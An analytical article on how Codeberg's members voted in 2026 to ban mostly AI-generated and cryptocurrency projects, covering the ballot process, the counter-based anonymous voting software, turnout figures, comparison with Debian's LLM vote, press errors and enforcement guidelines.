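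Members can reasonably want a private place to try out ideas, but once the pull request appeared, the text was no longer a private draft, and the people it would affect had an interest in hearing the arguments. The blogger マリウス first heard of the change from a banner on the site, after the members had decided. マリウス acknowledged that a members' assembly is more process than most platforms offer, but wanted the banner to appear earlier, with a link to a discussion or a poll.

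Codeberg had consulted more widely a year earlier, when it discussed its new licence rules with the community as well as its members. The bylaws did not require it to do so again, but showing the same banner in early July, with a link to the pull request, would have taken little work and still left the decision with the members.

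## The assembly and the 14-day online ballot

Codeberg's members discussed the motions live at their assembly and then had 14 days to vote online. Codeberg's announcement of the result did not include the date of the assembly, the number of people who attended, or the day the ballot opened. Both dates have to be inferred from other people's posts.

### The timeline

The best evidence for the assembly's date is *Codeberg MV im CCCHH* (lilly, 2026), an invitation to follow the meeting together in the rooms of a Hamburg hacker club on the evening of 28 June. ("MV" is short for *Mitgliederversammlung*, a members' assembly.) The meeting would take place mainly online. The club is a member of Codeberg e.V., but lilly could not yet promise that other members would be able to vote from the room. This hardly mattered for the AI motions, because members voted on them after the meeting.

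OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) gives 22 July as the end of the ballot, so the 14-day vote must have opened around 8 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May | Last day for the Presidium to send the invitation |
| 14 June | Last day for members to submit motions, unless the assembly accepts one as urgent |
| 28 June | Assembly, according to the Hamburg club |
| 29 June | Pull request 1253, with the AI clause, appears |
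| 2 July | Pull request 1254, on cryptocurrency projects, appears |
| About 8 July | Ballot opens |
| 22 July | Ballot closes |
| 23 July | Codeberg publishes the result |

The dates in May and June before the assembly are deadlines, worked out from the bylaws. The invitation may have gone out earlier.

マリウス dated the AI clause to 29 June and the cryptocurrency clause to 2 July, so both appeared after the scheduled date of the assembly that was supposed to discuss them. Yet the title of the AI pull request began with "Proposal Assembly 2026", according to a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*. Perhaps members already had the text, through the invitation or their private forum, and someone posted it publicly after the meeting. The meeting may also have taken place later than planned, since lilly's notice was posted three weeks ahead and gives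 only the planned date.

If members did have the text first, outsiders saw the clause only once its wording was final. They could still try to persuade members to vote against it, but they could not improve it.

### One member's account

A member who was entitled to vote later described the process on Hacker News. The account is one person's recollection, and they were unhappy with how the discussion had gone.

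At the assembly, each proposal got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. The text was already final, so members could ask what it meant but not change it. One member asked about the server load the presenters had mentioned, wanting to know whether the generated code shared on Codeberg was really a problem. They admit they phrased the question badly, and the answer was about bots scraping the site.

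It was a good question, because the ban does nothing about scrapers and members needed to know how much of the load came from generated projects. In a written discussion, someone could have cleared up the misunderstanding within minutes. The member called the session pretty useless compared with commenting on the pull request.

The member also did not know how many of the association's more than 1,000 members had come to the meeting and how many had only received an email, which the member jokingly summarized as "Wanna ban AI? Vote now!" The email's actual subject line was "New poll on polls.codeberg.org".

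The poll question in the email, headed "Disallow vibe-coded projects (Terms of Use amendment)", asked whether the member agreed to the changes in the pull request. The email included links to the pull request and the voting page, along with a personal token, a long random code that works as a one-time password. The member remembered that the voting page showed the text of the amendment and let voters agree, disagree or abstain.

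The heading was a poor summary of the clause, which also covers generated code that someone has carefully reviewed. The pull request's title, which referred to prohibiting "LLM-extrusions", was even less neutral. A member who read only the heading could have thought they were voting for a narrower rule than the one that passed, though the voting page also showed the amendment, which reduced that risk.

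Members who followed the link to the pull request also found an argument for voting yes. According to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, the proposal described LLMs as bad for maintainability, destructive to the environment and backed by corporations that support war crimes. People normally argue for their own motions, but Codeberg could have helped members who missed the meeting by asking an opponent for a statement of similar length and putting both in the email.

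An online assembly with several other motions to get through may have time for only a few minutes of questions. Members had much more time to read and argue during the two weeks of voting, but they could no longer change the text.

After the result came out, users who had not been able to vote asked questions on the pull request. The member reported that Codeberg closed that discussion and directed people to a chat room. The Presidium locked the page for the cryptocurrency motion because of what it called apparent brigading from external sites, according to traeai's copy of the thread.

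### A token and a counter

Codeberg runs its ballots on its own software and publishes the source code, so anyone can look up how it is meant to work. The program is small and dates from 2020 or earlier. Codeberg describes its main idea in the accompanying notes as "maximum privacy and anonymity".

For each poll, the program generates 40-character tokens, stores them in a database and emails them to the participants. A voter pastes their token into a form and chooses an answer. The program then marks the token as used and adds one to the counter for that answer. It keeps no ballot that connects the answer to the token. The email to members said the same and added that the system would not associate a token with a person or an internet address.

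The tokens are long to stop people from guessing them. Even if they contained only digits, there would be 10^40 possible tokens. If 1,000 of those were valid, a random guess would have a 1 in 10^37 chance of matching one.

Each token works in only one poll, even when several polls run at once. Codeberg therefore cannot tell whether the people who voted to ban mostly AI-generated projects also voted to ban cryptocurrency projects. Keeping the answers separate makes it harder to identify anyone from an unusual combination of votes.

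Secrecy is useful in an association where many active people know each other. A member with an AI-assisted project on the site could vote against the ban without drawing attention, and a member of the Presidium could vote against a popular motion without having to explain why.

Voters still have to place some trust in the administrators, because the program that emails the tokens has to handle each member's address and token together, at least briefly. Codeberg says it doesn't know which token went to which user, but voters can't check that it keeps no record. Anyone with such a record could look up whether a member had voted, but would not find the member's answer in the database.

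There may be a way around this, because since February 2020 the program has kept each token in the database and marked it with the time of use. If an administrator watching the counters sees "disagree" rise by one at 14:03, and only one token has that timestamp, they know how its owner voted and can identify the owner from the email record. Recording just the day, or no time at all, would make this much harder.

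### Secrecy without a recount

Codeberg's voting system has no paper ballots that people could recount after a dispute. If a bug had added some of the "disagree" votes to "agree", the totals would have looked normal, and nobody could have found the error by counting again. Programmers can search the published code for such a bug, but voters cannot know whether the server ran exactly that code.

The number of used tokens can still be checked against the sum of the three counters, which for the AI ban was 516. The two should be equal, and a mismatch, such as 520 votes from 516 tokens, would show that something went wrong. But this check cannot detect a vote counted for the wrong answer, because the sum stays the same.

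It also cannot detect extra votes added by someone with access to the database, who could mark unused tokens as used and raise a counter by the same number. About half of the active members did not vote, leaving roughly 500 unused tokens. A member would discover the fraud only by trying to vote and finding their token already used, so those who never intended to vote would not notice.

Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the July ballot, and the margin was wide enough that a few stray votes would not have changed the result. But members had to trust the small group that runs the association and its servers to report the totals correctly. Andreas Shimokawa, who maintains the systems and sits on the Presidium, has also worked on the poll software. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small association, which is a good reason to let voters check the count themselves.

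Tracking codes are one way to let voters check the result. Each voter receives a code when they vote. After the ballot closes, the organisers publish every code with the answer next to it, so voters can look for their own code and anyone can add up the answers. Researchers often assume that voters find tracking codes more intuitive than methods based on complex cryptography, but nobody had previously tested systematically how usable and trustworthy people found them. Nissen, Kulyk and colleagues tested two versions with 306 people in *Design and Evaluation of Verifiable Voting Systems Based on Tracking Code Verification*.

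The drawback is that a voter can use the code to prove how they voted. An employer could demand to see it, or someone who paid for a vote could use it to check how the vote was cast. Codeberg's counter gives voters no such proof. This is only partial protection, because a member can still sell or give away the token before using it, even though the bylaws forbid transferring a vote.

In a ballot on hosting rules, bribery seems less likely than a software bug, so Codeberg would probably gain more than it would lose by publishing the list, which would have had 516 lines. Codeberg would need to issue a new code when each member votes instead of publishing the emailed tokens, because the mail system has already handled those tokens together with members' addresses.

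Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, gives its voters this kind of check. Under the constitution that Debian (2022) ratified, the project's secretary lists all the votes after a ballot in enough detail for anyone to verify the result. The list does not identify voters, but each voter can confirm that it includes their vote. For the vote on LLMs described in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the project also planned to record who had voted. Comparing that record with the number of ballots makes it much harder to add votes unnoticed for people who did not vote.

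### Debian's ballot with eight options

Debian started discussing LLMs on 23 July, the day Codeberg published its result. Debian had to decide how its own contributors may use AI, whereas Codeberg had voted on which projects other people may host. Matthias Geiger, who proposed a ban at Debian, listed Codeberg's pull request among the sources for his ideas and wording.

Codeberg's members could accept or reject one text, whereas any Debian developer can add a competing text to the ballot if five others sponsor it. Proposers can amend their texts during the discussion unless one of their sponsors objects within 24 hours. All of this takes place on a mailing list that anyone can read. Debian's discussion lasted three weeks, the normal maximum, and produced eight options. Voting ran from 15 to 28 August.

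Developers could rank the eight options and "None of the above" in order of preference. The table shows how many ranked each option above and below "None of the above".

| Option | Position | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban contributions made with LLMs, through a change to Debian's Social Contract | 144 | 257 |
| 2 | Allow AI-assisted contributions on conditions, including disclosure of significant use | 267 | 139 |
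| 3 | Reject LLMs as far as practical and require people to write their own messages | 176 | 230 |
| 4 | Accept AI-assisted work on Debian if the submitter understands it and takes responsibility | 259 | 146 |
| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI, and hold all contributions to the same standards | 281 | 126 |
| 6 | Encourage people to avoid AI where practical but leave the choice to them | 276 | 133 |
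| 7 | Ban AI output from direct contributions but allow AI for research and analysis | 213 | 192 |
| 8 | Encourage people to avoid LLMs because of the damage to the climate | 225 | 176 |

Option 1 needed three votes in favour for every vote against, because the Social Contract is one of Debian's founding documents. It did not even get a simple majority. Option 3 needed only a simple majority and also failed, which left six options.

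Debian then compared the remaining options in pairs, using a Condorcet method. If a voter ranks option 5 second and option 2 fourth, that ballot counts for option 5 in the contest between them, whatever the voter put first. An option that wins all its contests wins the vote. Option 5 won all of its contests, the closest by 203 to 148 against option 2. If the options had beaten each other in a circle, Debian would have discarded the weakest victories, those with the fewest votes on the winning side, until a winner emerged.

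The figures for option 7, a ban, are the most relevant to Codeberg. More developers ranked it above "None of the above" than below it, so Debian might have adopted it in a yes/no vote. But nearly two thirds of the developers with a preference between options 5 and 7 favored option 5, which was more permissive, by 251 to 139.

The comparison isn't exact, because "None of the above" is not quite the same as a no vote, and people might have thought differently about option 7 without alternatives on the ballot. Still, six quite different policies each had majority support against "None of the above". If the ballot had offered only one text, whoever wrote it could have had a large say in which policy Debian adopted.

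Something similar may have happened at Codeberg. In a hypothetical vote, 100 members choose between the AI ban, resource limits for every project and no change. Forty prefer the ban, then limits, then no change. Thirty prefer limits, then the ban, then no change. The other thirty prefer no change, then limits, then the ban. If members can vote only for or against the ban, it passes by 70 to 30. If they can rank all three options, limits beat the ban by 60 to 40 and beat no change by 70 to 30.

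These numbers are invented, and the real members may well have preferred the ban to any alternative. The July ballot recorded no second choices, so nobody can tell from it. Members could in principle have submitted a rival motion on resource limits, but only if they had heard about the ban before the mid-June deadline. If the two motions had then been put to separate yes/no votes, both could have passed, and Codeberg would have had to work out how the rules fitted together.

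Debian's method also has drawbacks. Voters had to compare eight long texts, several of which overlapped, and the winning one leaves most decisions to individual contributors. A Codeberg member could understand the question in a minute and knew exactly what a yes would add to the terms. A yes/no vote works well when the only realistic options are the new rule and the old one, as with a routine correction to the terms. But there were several serious alternatives for AI-generated projects, and a ballot with three or four of them would have been manageable.

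Codeberg could run such a ballot and still use counters. Four options make six pairs, and each pair needs two counters, one for each side, so the program would need 12. Each ballot would add one to up to six of them, and the program could then discard the ranking. This would also avoid a weakness in publishing complete rankings, as Debian does. Nine choices can be put in 362,880 different orders, so someone buying votes could tell each voter to use an unusual order and then look for it in the published list. But as with the counters Codeberg uses now, there would be no ballots to recount.

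## Counting the votes and reading the result

Codeberg's members cast 516 ballots on the ban: 358 for, 144 against and 14 abstentions. Codeberg called the turnout high, at around 50% of active members. The totals were public on 22 July, the day the ballot closed. Holwerda's article, which readers were discussing that afternoon, linked to them on the pull request. Codeberg announced the same figures the next day.

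How large the yes vote looks depends on what it is divided by.

| Yes votes as a share of | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for or against | 358 of 502 | 71.3% |
| All ballots, including abstentions | 358 of 516 | 69.4% |
| All active members, whether or not they voted | 358 of about 1,030 | About 35% |

The association's rules compare yes votes with no votes, so the share that matters is the 71.3% who voted yes. That only 35% of all members voted yes is a poor argument against the result, because when half the members vote, even a unanimous vote reaches only 50% of the membership.

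### How many people could vote

Codeberg did not publish the number of people entitled to vote. If turnout was exactly 50%, the 516 ballots imply 1,032 eligible voters, but "around 50%" could also mean 45% (about 1,150 people) or 55% (about 940). Across that range, the 358 yes votes came from between 31% and 38% of eligible voters. They would have been a majority of all voting members only if the association had fewer than 716, and it already had 793 in late 2025.

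Turnout can also be estimated from the membership figures. In late 2025, about 66% of members could vote. If that was still true of the 1,691 paying members Codeberg reported in the first half of 2026, about 1,110 people could vote in July and turnout was 46%, which is consistent with "around 50%".

Either way, the number of voting members had grown by at least about 30% in well under a year. New members can vote immediately, but it is unlikely that supporters of the ban signed up to pass it, because the association already had its 1,691 members in mid-May, about six weeks before the AI clause appeared in public. The newcomers were also too few to decide the vote unless they turned out in unusual numbers. If about 240 of the 1,032 were new and half of them voted, they cast 120 ballots. Even if all 120 were yes votes, the ban would have passed without them, by 238 to 144.

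Turnout was higher when the association was tiny. In the 2019 poll on the bylaws, 32 of 38 active members took part, or 84%. Codeberg's *Monthly Report February 2020* (2020) lists 25 votes for a new auditor, 2 against and 14 members who did not vote, a turnout of 66%. People who have just founded an association tend to vote in it, so a fall to 50% among a thousand members is hardly surprising.

Debian offers a better comparison because its electorate is almost the same size. In its August vote on LLMs, Debian (2026) counted 425 ballots from an electorate of 1,045 developers, a turnout of 41%. Codeberg therefore had reason to call its own turnout high, but the gap doesn't prove that its members cared more, because Debian's ballot took much longer to fill in.

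### How firm the result was

The ban passed by 214 votes. To stop it, 107 of the 358 people who voted yes would have had to vote no instead. That would have produced a tie at 251 each, which counts as rejection. Even if all 14 abstainers had voted no, the ban would still have passed, 358 to 158.

It is harder to rule out that the members who did not vote could have changed the result, because there were about as many of them as there were voters. If all 516 had voted for or against, 365 of them, or 71%, would have had to oppose the ban to bring each side to 509 votes. That is about the same as the share of for-or-against votes that supported the ban.

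Members chose whether to vote, and people who care about a question are more likely to vote on it, which means the voters were not a random half of the membership. If they had been, the share in favour among all members would very likely be within three percentage points of 71%. Opponents would have won if another 214 members, or 41% of the non-voters, had voted no and nobody else had turned out. But every member entitled to vote received a link by email and had two weeks to use it, so a member who strongly opposed the ban could easily have voted against it.

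The ban would also have passed if it had needed two thirds of the recorded votes, as a change to the bylaws does. That would have been 344 votes if abstentions count and 335 if they don't, and the ban received only 14 more than the higher number. It would have failed under the Civil Code's default of three quarters for new bylaws, which would have required 377 of the 502 votes for or against.

If new bans had required a two-thirds majority, this one would have narrowly passed. A three-quarters requirement would have blocked it, even though supporters outnumbered opponents by about five to two.

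### The count for the training-data motion

Codeberg's announcement gives no figures for the other AI motion, the promise not to train AI on users' code and data. Slashdot's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency and LLM-Generated Code Projects* (2026), relaying Posch's (2026) report of the same name, says only that the motion "easily passed". That fits Codeberg's remark that the ban on mostly AI-generated projects was the more controversial of the two, but an easy win could mean 80% or 98%. Someone from Codeberg posted the result of the vote on banning cryptocurrency projects as a picture, so traeai's text copy of the discussion has only the words "This has passed."

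The missing count for the promise would help readers interpret the vote on the ban, because anyone who backed the promise also backed its closing judgement against LLMs. Suppose the same 516 people voted on both motions and 480 supported the promise. Only 36 did not, so at least 108 of the ban's 144 opponents must have supported it. Most opponents would then have shared Codeberg's objections to LLMs and disliked only this remedy. If the promise had received 380 votes, most opponents of the ban could have been people who like the technology.

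Codeberg has the total for the promise, and publishing it would reveal nothing about any one member.

### What the press got wrong

Holwerda's article on OSnews, a technology news site, appeared first and made the largest claims. Its headline called the vote overwhelming. Whether five yes votes for every two no votes is overwhelming is a matter of taste. Few people would object to the word in a national referendum, but the members were unusually divided compared with Codeberg's earlier polls, which ended 28 to 0 and 25 to 2.

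The ban received over 70% of the votes cast, but the statement that "over 70% of Codeberg members" voted for it is wrong. About 35% of active members voted yes, or about 21% of all paying members, many of whom were not eligible to vote.

A reader called Alfman pointed out under Holwerda's article that the phrase "complete ban" was wrong too. Alfman defends AI assistants but was "not really bothered" by the rule, and saw no problem with banning projects that nobody had thought much about or understood. A member with the same views could well have voted yes. Holwerda's article treats all 358 yes votes as votes against AI, but some may have come from people who use AI every day.

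To support that reading, the article cites polls in which 70% to 80% of respondents oppose AI. The similarity to Codeberg's 71% is a coincidence. A person can dislike what AI companies do and still think a code host should accept generated programs, or like AI tools but not want a donation-funded host to pay for storing their output.

Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) correctly reported a 71% majority but placed the vote at the assembly on 23 July, a day after the online ballot had closed. It also described the ban as covering generated code "lacking human oversight", a condition that does not appear in the clause. A developer who carefully reviews a mostly generated project could therefore read the article and wrongly conclude that the project is allowed.

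Slashdot's summary misdescribed the training-data motion as a ban on scraping projects for LLMs, but the motion binds only Codeberg. OMG! Ubuntu covered the vote better, giving the count and turnout and explaining that "mostly" makes this less than a blanket ban, although it called the association a "company".

### Members and users

Only users who join and pay have a say in the association through its yearly assembly, though Codeberg wrote in its letter of late 2025 that the assembly "guarantees that the matters of the association are in the hands of its users". The site had over 200,000 accounts, so there was roughly one voter in July for every 390 accounts and one yes vote for every 560. Even if only one account in ten was in regular use, there were fewer than three voters for every 100 active accounts.

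In traeai's copy of the cryptocurrency discussion, one commenter mistakenly believed that anyone could have taken part in the poll. When the Presidium locked that discussion, it stressed that the membership "as a whole" had made the decision. That is legally right, since a valid majority decides for the whole association, but it doesn't help non-members whose projects have to leave.

Nobody knows how the users would have voted. They include the people whose projects the ban affects, who had the most reason to oppose it, but also many who chose Codeberg because they share its aims and who might have backed the ban as strongly as the members did. A poll of users, like the one マリウス suggested, could have given a rough idea. Even with some duplicate accounts and outside visitors, a result far from 71% would have been useful to the members before they voted.

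Ronacher objected that a democratic vote "says nothing about whether the decision is a good one", particularly for people who already depend on the platform. That goes a little far, because the members pay for the servers and some of them maintain projects there, so their opinion is some evidence about what the site can afford and what its projects need. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to developers who have to move, since few of the voters were likely to be among them.

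### Programmers at large

The vote is a poor guide to what programmers in general think, because the voters selected themselves. They had to prefer a small nonprofit forge to GitHub, or at least care enough about one to support it, then apply for active membership and pay dues. Only about half of these active members voted. People who dislike big technology companies are more likely to take each of these steps, and probably also more likely to dislike LLMs.

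A filter like this can reverse a majority. Suppose that, of 1,000 programmers, 300 support the ban and 700 oppose it. If 6% of the supporters join and vote but only 1% of the opponents do, the result is 18 votes to 7, or 72% in favour, even though 70% of the whole group is against the ban. These numbers are invented, and the real difference between the two rates may be much smaller, but nothing in the July ballot would reveal it.

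Debian's vote is a useful check on Codeberg's result because Debian's developers are also free-software volunteers and voted only a month later. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and it says they can substantially improve contributors' productivity. Among voters with a preference between that option and a ban on LLM contributions, 287 preferred the winning option and 115 preferred the ban. The 71.4% who preferred not to ban LLM contributions almost exactly match the share of Codeberg voters who supported its ban.

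A person could reasonably have voted for Codeberg's ban and against Debian's, because the votes were on different questions and Debian's proposed ban was stricter, covering anything written "with the use or assistance" of an LLM. But Debian developers' clear rejection of a ban is hard to reconcile with Holwerda's argument that programming is a form of art and that programmers are therefore naturally against AI.

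Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported on more than 49,000 developers, about 95 times as many people as voted at Codeberg. Their views did not split simply for and against AI either, since more of them were using AI tools than before but fewer trusted those tools. The sample was not random. Our World in Data points out that people who often use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are more likely to see its survey. A larger sample does not remove this bias, but respondents did not have to join an association with a mission, as Codeberg's voters did.

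The bias at Codeberg may also grow. Ronacher expects developers in the middle to leave because they can't tell whether the rule covers them. One Slashdot commenter who had been putting off a move from GitHub took the ban as a reason to start. If enough people leave or arrive for these reasons, a second vote on the same clause could produce a larger majority even if no member changed their mind.

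## From the result to a working rule

Codeberg added the AI clause to its Terms of Use within about a day of the ballot closing. Linuxiac reported on 23 July that the restriction was already there. On 24 July Posch linked to the two commits (recorded changes to the text) that added the AI clause and the cryptocurrency clause.

Codeberg didn't announce an effective date. It referred to a "planned" change near the top of its post and linked to the change "added" to the terms at the end. In traeai's copy of the cryptocurrency discussion, one user asked whether the results applied at once, and another replied that they did and that members could amend or revoke them in a later vote. So a project that complied with the terms on 21 July could break them two days later even if its code hadn't changed.

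Ordinary users learned of this from the banner that マリウス saw on the day the matter was settled. Only people who open the website see the banner, so developers who send their changes through Git from their own computers, or whose programs are finished, might not see it for months. Codeberg could have emailed them, as it had emailed every user about its new privacy policy nine months earlier. An email would have mattered more this time, because some users could lose their place on the site.

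### The informal guidelines

Codeberg ended its announcement with "early, but informal guidelines". It admitted that it could not give developers an easy answer, and sorted typical cases by how likely the new rule was to affect them.

| What Codeberg expects | Cases it listed |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with an active community that maintains the software; projects with a significant history from before LLMs; projects whose maintainers accepted LLM-generated contributions but otherwise don't use LLMs heavily |
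| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Side projects and experiments that use few resources; specific tools and scripts that would be unlikely to find a community anyway |
| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects that LLM agents created by themselves; projects written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs; projects that use far more storage or CI/CD time than the people involved could have needed by hand; projects heavily tied to the LLM ecosystem; users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them |

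Under the clause, all that matters is whether AI tools wrote most of the code. The guidelines also consider a project's age, its community, its use of the machines and even its subject. The announcement's reasons were mostly about costs and collaboration. These factors fit those reasons better than the clause does, but they also produce different answers from the clause.

Some of the guidelines are more lenient than the clause, which has no exception for old, popular or small projects. Others are stricter. Codeberg listed users who send generated pull requests to maintainers who have forbidden them as possibly unwelcome, but these users don't break the clause if all their own projects are handwritten. Codeberg's example of a project tied to the LLM ecosystem was an LLM-written tool that makes LLMs easier to use. A handwritten program for running an LLM on a laptop is just as closely tied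 to that ecosystem, and the clause allows it.

The groups also overlap, and Codeberg didn't explain which one takes priority. A program with an active community and heavy use of LLMs fits both the group that is unlikely to be affected and the group that may no longer be welcome.

### Three invented projects

Suppose two people have maintained a photo catalogue since 2011 and wrote its first 40,000 lines by hand. In 2025 they started using an LLM for nearly all new work, and the LLM has since added 50,000 lines. By line count, 56% of the program is now AI-generated, so it breaks the clause. Under the guidelines, the program is unlikely to be affected because of its long history, but possibly unwelcome because its maintainers use an LLM heavily. It would probably stay, because Codeberg presented a significant history as a reason not to worry, and this program had 14 years of history before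 2025.

A year earlier, when the LLM had added only 30,000 lines, the same program was 43% generated and complied with the clause. Its maintainers were already using an LLM heavily, though, so it was no more welcome under the guidelines than it is now. If the project had started in 2024 instead of 2011, it would have had little history to protect it, and it could have been unwelcome even if its developer had carefully kept the generated share below half.

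A small script is an easier case. Suppose someone asks an LLM for a 200-line script that renames scanned receipts by date, then uploads it in case a friend wants it. The clause bans the script because it is entirely AI-generated, but Codeberg would probably tolerate it, since it takes up a few kilobytes and would never have attracted a community.

Codeberg compared this tolerance to its treatment of private repositories, but the Terms of Use explicitly allow small private repositories for things like notes and configuration files. They contain no such exception for small generated scripts. The owner of the receipt script is relying on a blog post, and Codeberg can change that policy with another post.

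The clause and the guidelines agree on programs built by AI agents. A hypothetical example is a video player that agents write and release with almost no human help. Each night they would publish a 60 MB version for each of eight platforms, 480 MB in total, and nobody would download them. The clause bans this project, and the project also matches at least three of the cases on the unwelcome list.

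Codeberg could have dealt with the video player without the ban. The player would pass the 1.5 GiB threshold for packages and attachments on the fourth night, and its owner should have requested more space before then. Codeberg already reserved the right in its FAQ to deny service to anyone whose usage it considers unreasonable or whose project slows the site for others.

| Invented project | Under the clause | Under the guidelines | Likely outcome |
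|---|---|---|---|
| Photo catalogue from 2011, now 56% generated | Banned | Fits both the safest and the least welcome group | Stays |
| The same catalogue at 43% | Allowed | Fits the same two groups | Stays |
| Catalogue from 2024, 43% generated, few users | Allowed | Possibly no longer welcome | Unclear |
| Receipt script | Banned | Discouraged but tolerated | Stays |
| Video player by AI agents | Banned | Possibly no longer welcome | Has to go eventually |

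The newer catalogue is the hardest case, because Codeberg would need another ground in its terms to remove a project that complies with the clause. One possible ground is a sentence that was already in the terms in March, which Dr_Jeff (2026) quoted in *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them*, an entry on a site where volunteers annotate terms of service. The sentence allows Codeberg to suspend any account used for activities that harm the association "directly or indirectly", even if the terms don't list those activities. Dr_Jeff's title interprets this very broadly, since criticism is not obviously harm, but the sentence is broad enough to cover a project that wastes donated resources.

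Members voted on the clause but not on the guidelines. This is not improper in itself, because the Presidium's job includes carrying out the assembly's decisions, and someone has to decide which cases to pursue first. Leaving a banned script alone is a choice about how to spend volunteers' time. The stricter items are harder to defend, because telling the owner of a permitted project to look elsewhere comes close to making a new rule for the site, which would need the members' approval.

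### Enforcement case by case

Codeberg promised no mass deletion "within days". It would not spend significant time or resources on scanning the site automatically, and its moderators would not list every offending project. They would work out how to apply the rule from individual cases like those in the guidelines. Even people whose projects were on the unwelcome list didn't need to move right away.

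Codeberg has more than 300,000 repositories and mostly volunteer staff, so it could hardly have planned anything else. If a moderator needed ten minutes to judge whether an LLM had written most of a project, checking 1% of the repositories would take 500 hours. Automatic scanning would be quicker but would produce false accusations, and Codeberg had complained in the same post about people wrongly accusing each other of using LLMs.

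If nobody searches for offenders, moderators will mostly learn about them when administrators notice projects that fill drives or keep the build machines busy, or when users report projects they dislike. Relying on administrators makes the ban close to the resource rule that its critics wanted. Relying on user reports is less fair, because a developer who openly credits an LLM is easier to report than one who deletes the credit.

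In the cryptocurrency discussion, a commenter called defnull addressed the risk of malicious reports. In traeai's copy, defnull argued that nobody has a right to get an AI or cryptocurrency project removed from Codeberg, so moderators can dismiss a false complaint without having to disprove it. Banning a project is also more work than leaving it alone. "We just need to get rid of the worst and most obvious offenders", defnull wrote.

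That should reassure anyone who feared a purge, but it does less for a developer whose project a moderator has decided to remove. In its announcement, Codeberg didn't mention a warning, a deadline for moving the data, or a way to appeal. The bylaws give an association member facing expulsion two weeks to respond, and Codeberg could offer project owners the same. This would take little extra work if Codeberg really intends to remove only the worst cases.

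One commenter who supported both bans but was not yet a member trusted the association to keep the site in good order, but would have liked more transparency about moderation. A public list of removals, with a sentence explaining each, would provide that and show developers what "mostly" means in practice. Ronacher's complaint that the word leaves too much to moderators would be somewhat weaker after 20 or 30 published decisions.

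### The record from August to early December

No removal or appeal under the AI clause appears to have become public by early December 2026. Moderators may have removed projects quietly, or asked owners to leave and met no protest. They may also have hardly used the clause. Codeberg had not published revised guidelines on its blog by 24 October, when the July announcement was still the newest post there.

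There were a few departures. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (K, 2026) reported that Helium, a web browser, removed its mirrors from Codeberg in August. A mirror is a copy of a project hosted mainly elsewhere, so the move had little effect on Helium, and Codeberg lost a well-known name more than a working community.

A few months after joining Codeberg, the blogger マリウス planned to leave and set up their own Git host, although none of their projects fell under either ban. They objected to relying on a platform that could rewrite its terms without properly announcing that it was considering a change. Another developer wrote in the cryptocurrency discussion that they would add no more projects and move away, although by their own reading none of their work was related to cryptocurrency. Codeberg can't keep people like these two by enforcing the rules gently,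 because their complaint is about what it might ban next.

Other projects were still moving to Codeberg. In September, Graser (2026) announced in *MovingPandas is moving to Codeberg* that the library, which analyses movement data, would leave GitHub within weeks. Graser had tested Codeberg for over a year and cited GitHub's declining performance. Trajectools was the largest of the projects that had already moved. The ban may not matter much to developers who write their code by hand and whose current host is slow.

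A handful of announcements can't show whether Codeberg has gained or lost projects because of the vote. Site-wide figures would help, but the domain outage on 18 November would make them harder to interpret. Codeberg tried to set up a workaround at codeberg.eu that morning, and some projects may have left afterwards for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The dispute over cryptocurrency projects

Members approved the cryptocurrency motion, pull request 1254, with vague wording, and the argument about its meaning started afterwards. The new text prohibits "content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects". The main record of the dispute is traeai's copy of the discussion, which lacks the pictures and may not include every comment.

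Before the result came out, a commenter suggested adding "but not limited to" after "such as". The person who opened the pull request put off small clarifications until after the vote, and added that its "whole spirit" made the list of examples open-ended anyway. Someone else then asked whether "cryptocurrency-related" had a definition. The next message in the copy announces that the motion passed.

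Users soon found projects that the phrase might cover. One user listed hash functions, digital signatures and software that lets computers agree on shared data. Cryptocurrencies depend on all of these, but they also have other uses. The same user had written a toolkit for a general data format that the cryptocurrency Cardano uses. Another user joked that Codeberg should ban the programming language Zig, because software behind the cryptocurrency Solana uses it. A later commenter pointed out that Zig's standard library includes the mathematical curve used for Bitcoin's signatures.

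Some objections came from people with more at stake. The developer of DirectDemocracy, an electronic voting app, had built in a currency called the drachma. Citizens would receive a daily basic income in drachmas, which would lose value over time so that nobody could profit from hoarding them. The developer had chosen Codeberg for its ethics and ruled out GitHub for the same reason. Another commenter argued that LGBTQ+ people in sanctioned countries use cryptocurrency to buy medicine and to pay for servers that get around internet censorship.

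Then defnull argued that the rule bans content that harms Codeberg's reputation, and that cryptocurrency is only an example of where such harm occurs. On this reading, the rule bans scams but not honest projects. One user objected that the pull request's title was "Disallow cryptocurrency projects", but later withdrew the objection because Daphne Preston-Kendal (dpk), whom Codeberg lists as a member of the Presidium, had confirmed defnull's reading. The confirmation is missing from the copy, but the Presidium also referred readers to defnull's comment in its closing message.

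defnull's reading of the text is strained. If a landlord bans "pets that damage the flat, such as dogs", most tenants will conclude that they can't keep even a well-behaved dog. defnull also conceded that a scam would have broken the terms before the vote, so on this reading the amendment changed almost nothing, though members who voted to "disallow cryptocurrency projects" may have thought it did more.

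The narrower version is much better policy. It lets Codeberg remove frauds without threatening a student who wants to build a toy currency, and DirectDemocracy can probably stay. But the clarification is a substantial change, since it takes most of a category out of the ban, and the Presidium made it by pointing to a comment. Users who read only the Terms of Use will still find the broad wording. Changing "cryptocurrency related projects" to "fraudulent cryptocurrency projects" would have put the Presidium's interpretation in the terms, where people look for it.

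Developers of cryptocurrency software got a stronger assurance than people who publish generated scripts. The Presidium holds that an honest wallet program doesn't break the rules. The receipt script breaks them, and its owner has only Codeberg's prediction that nobody will act. The word "mostly" was harder to reinterpret, because a script that an LLM wrote from start to finish is mostly AI-generated on any reading.

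### The locked discussions

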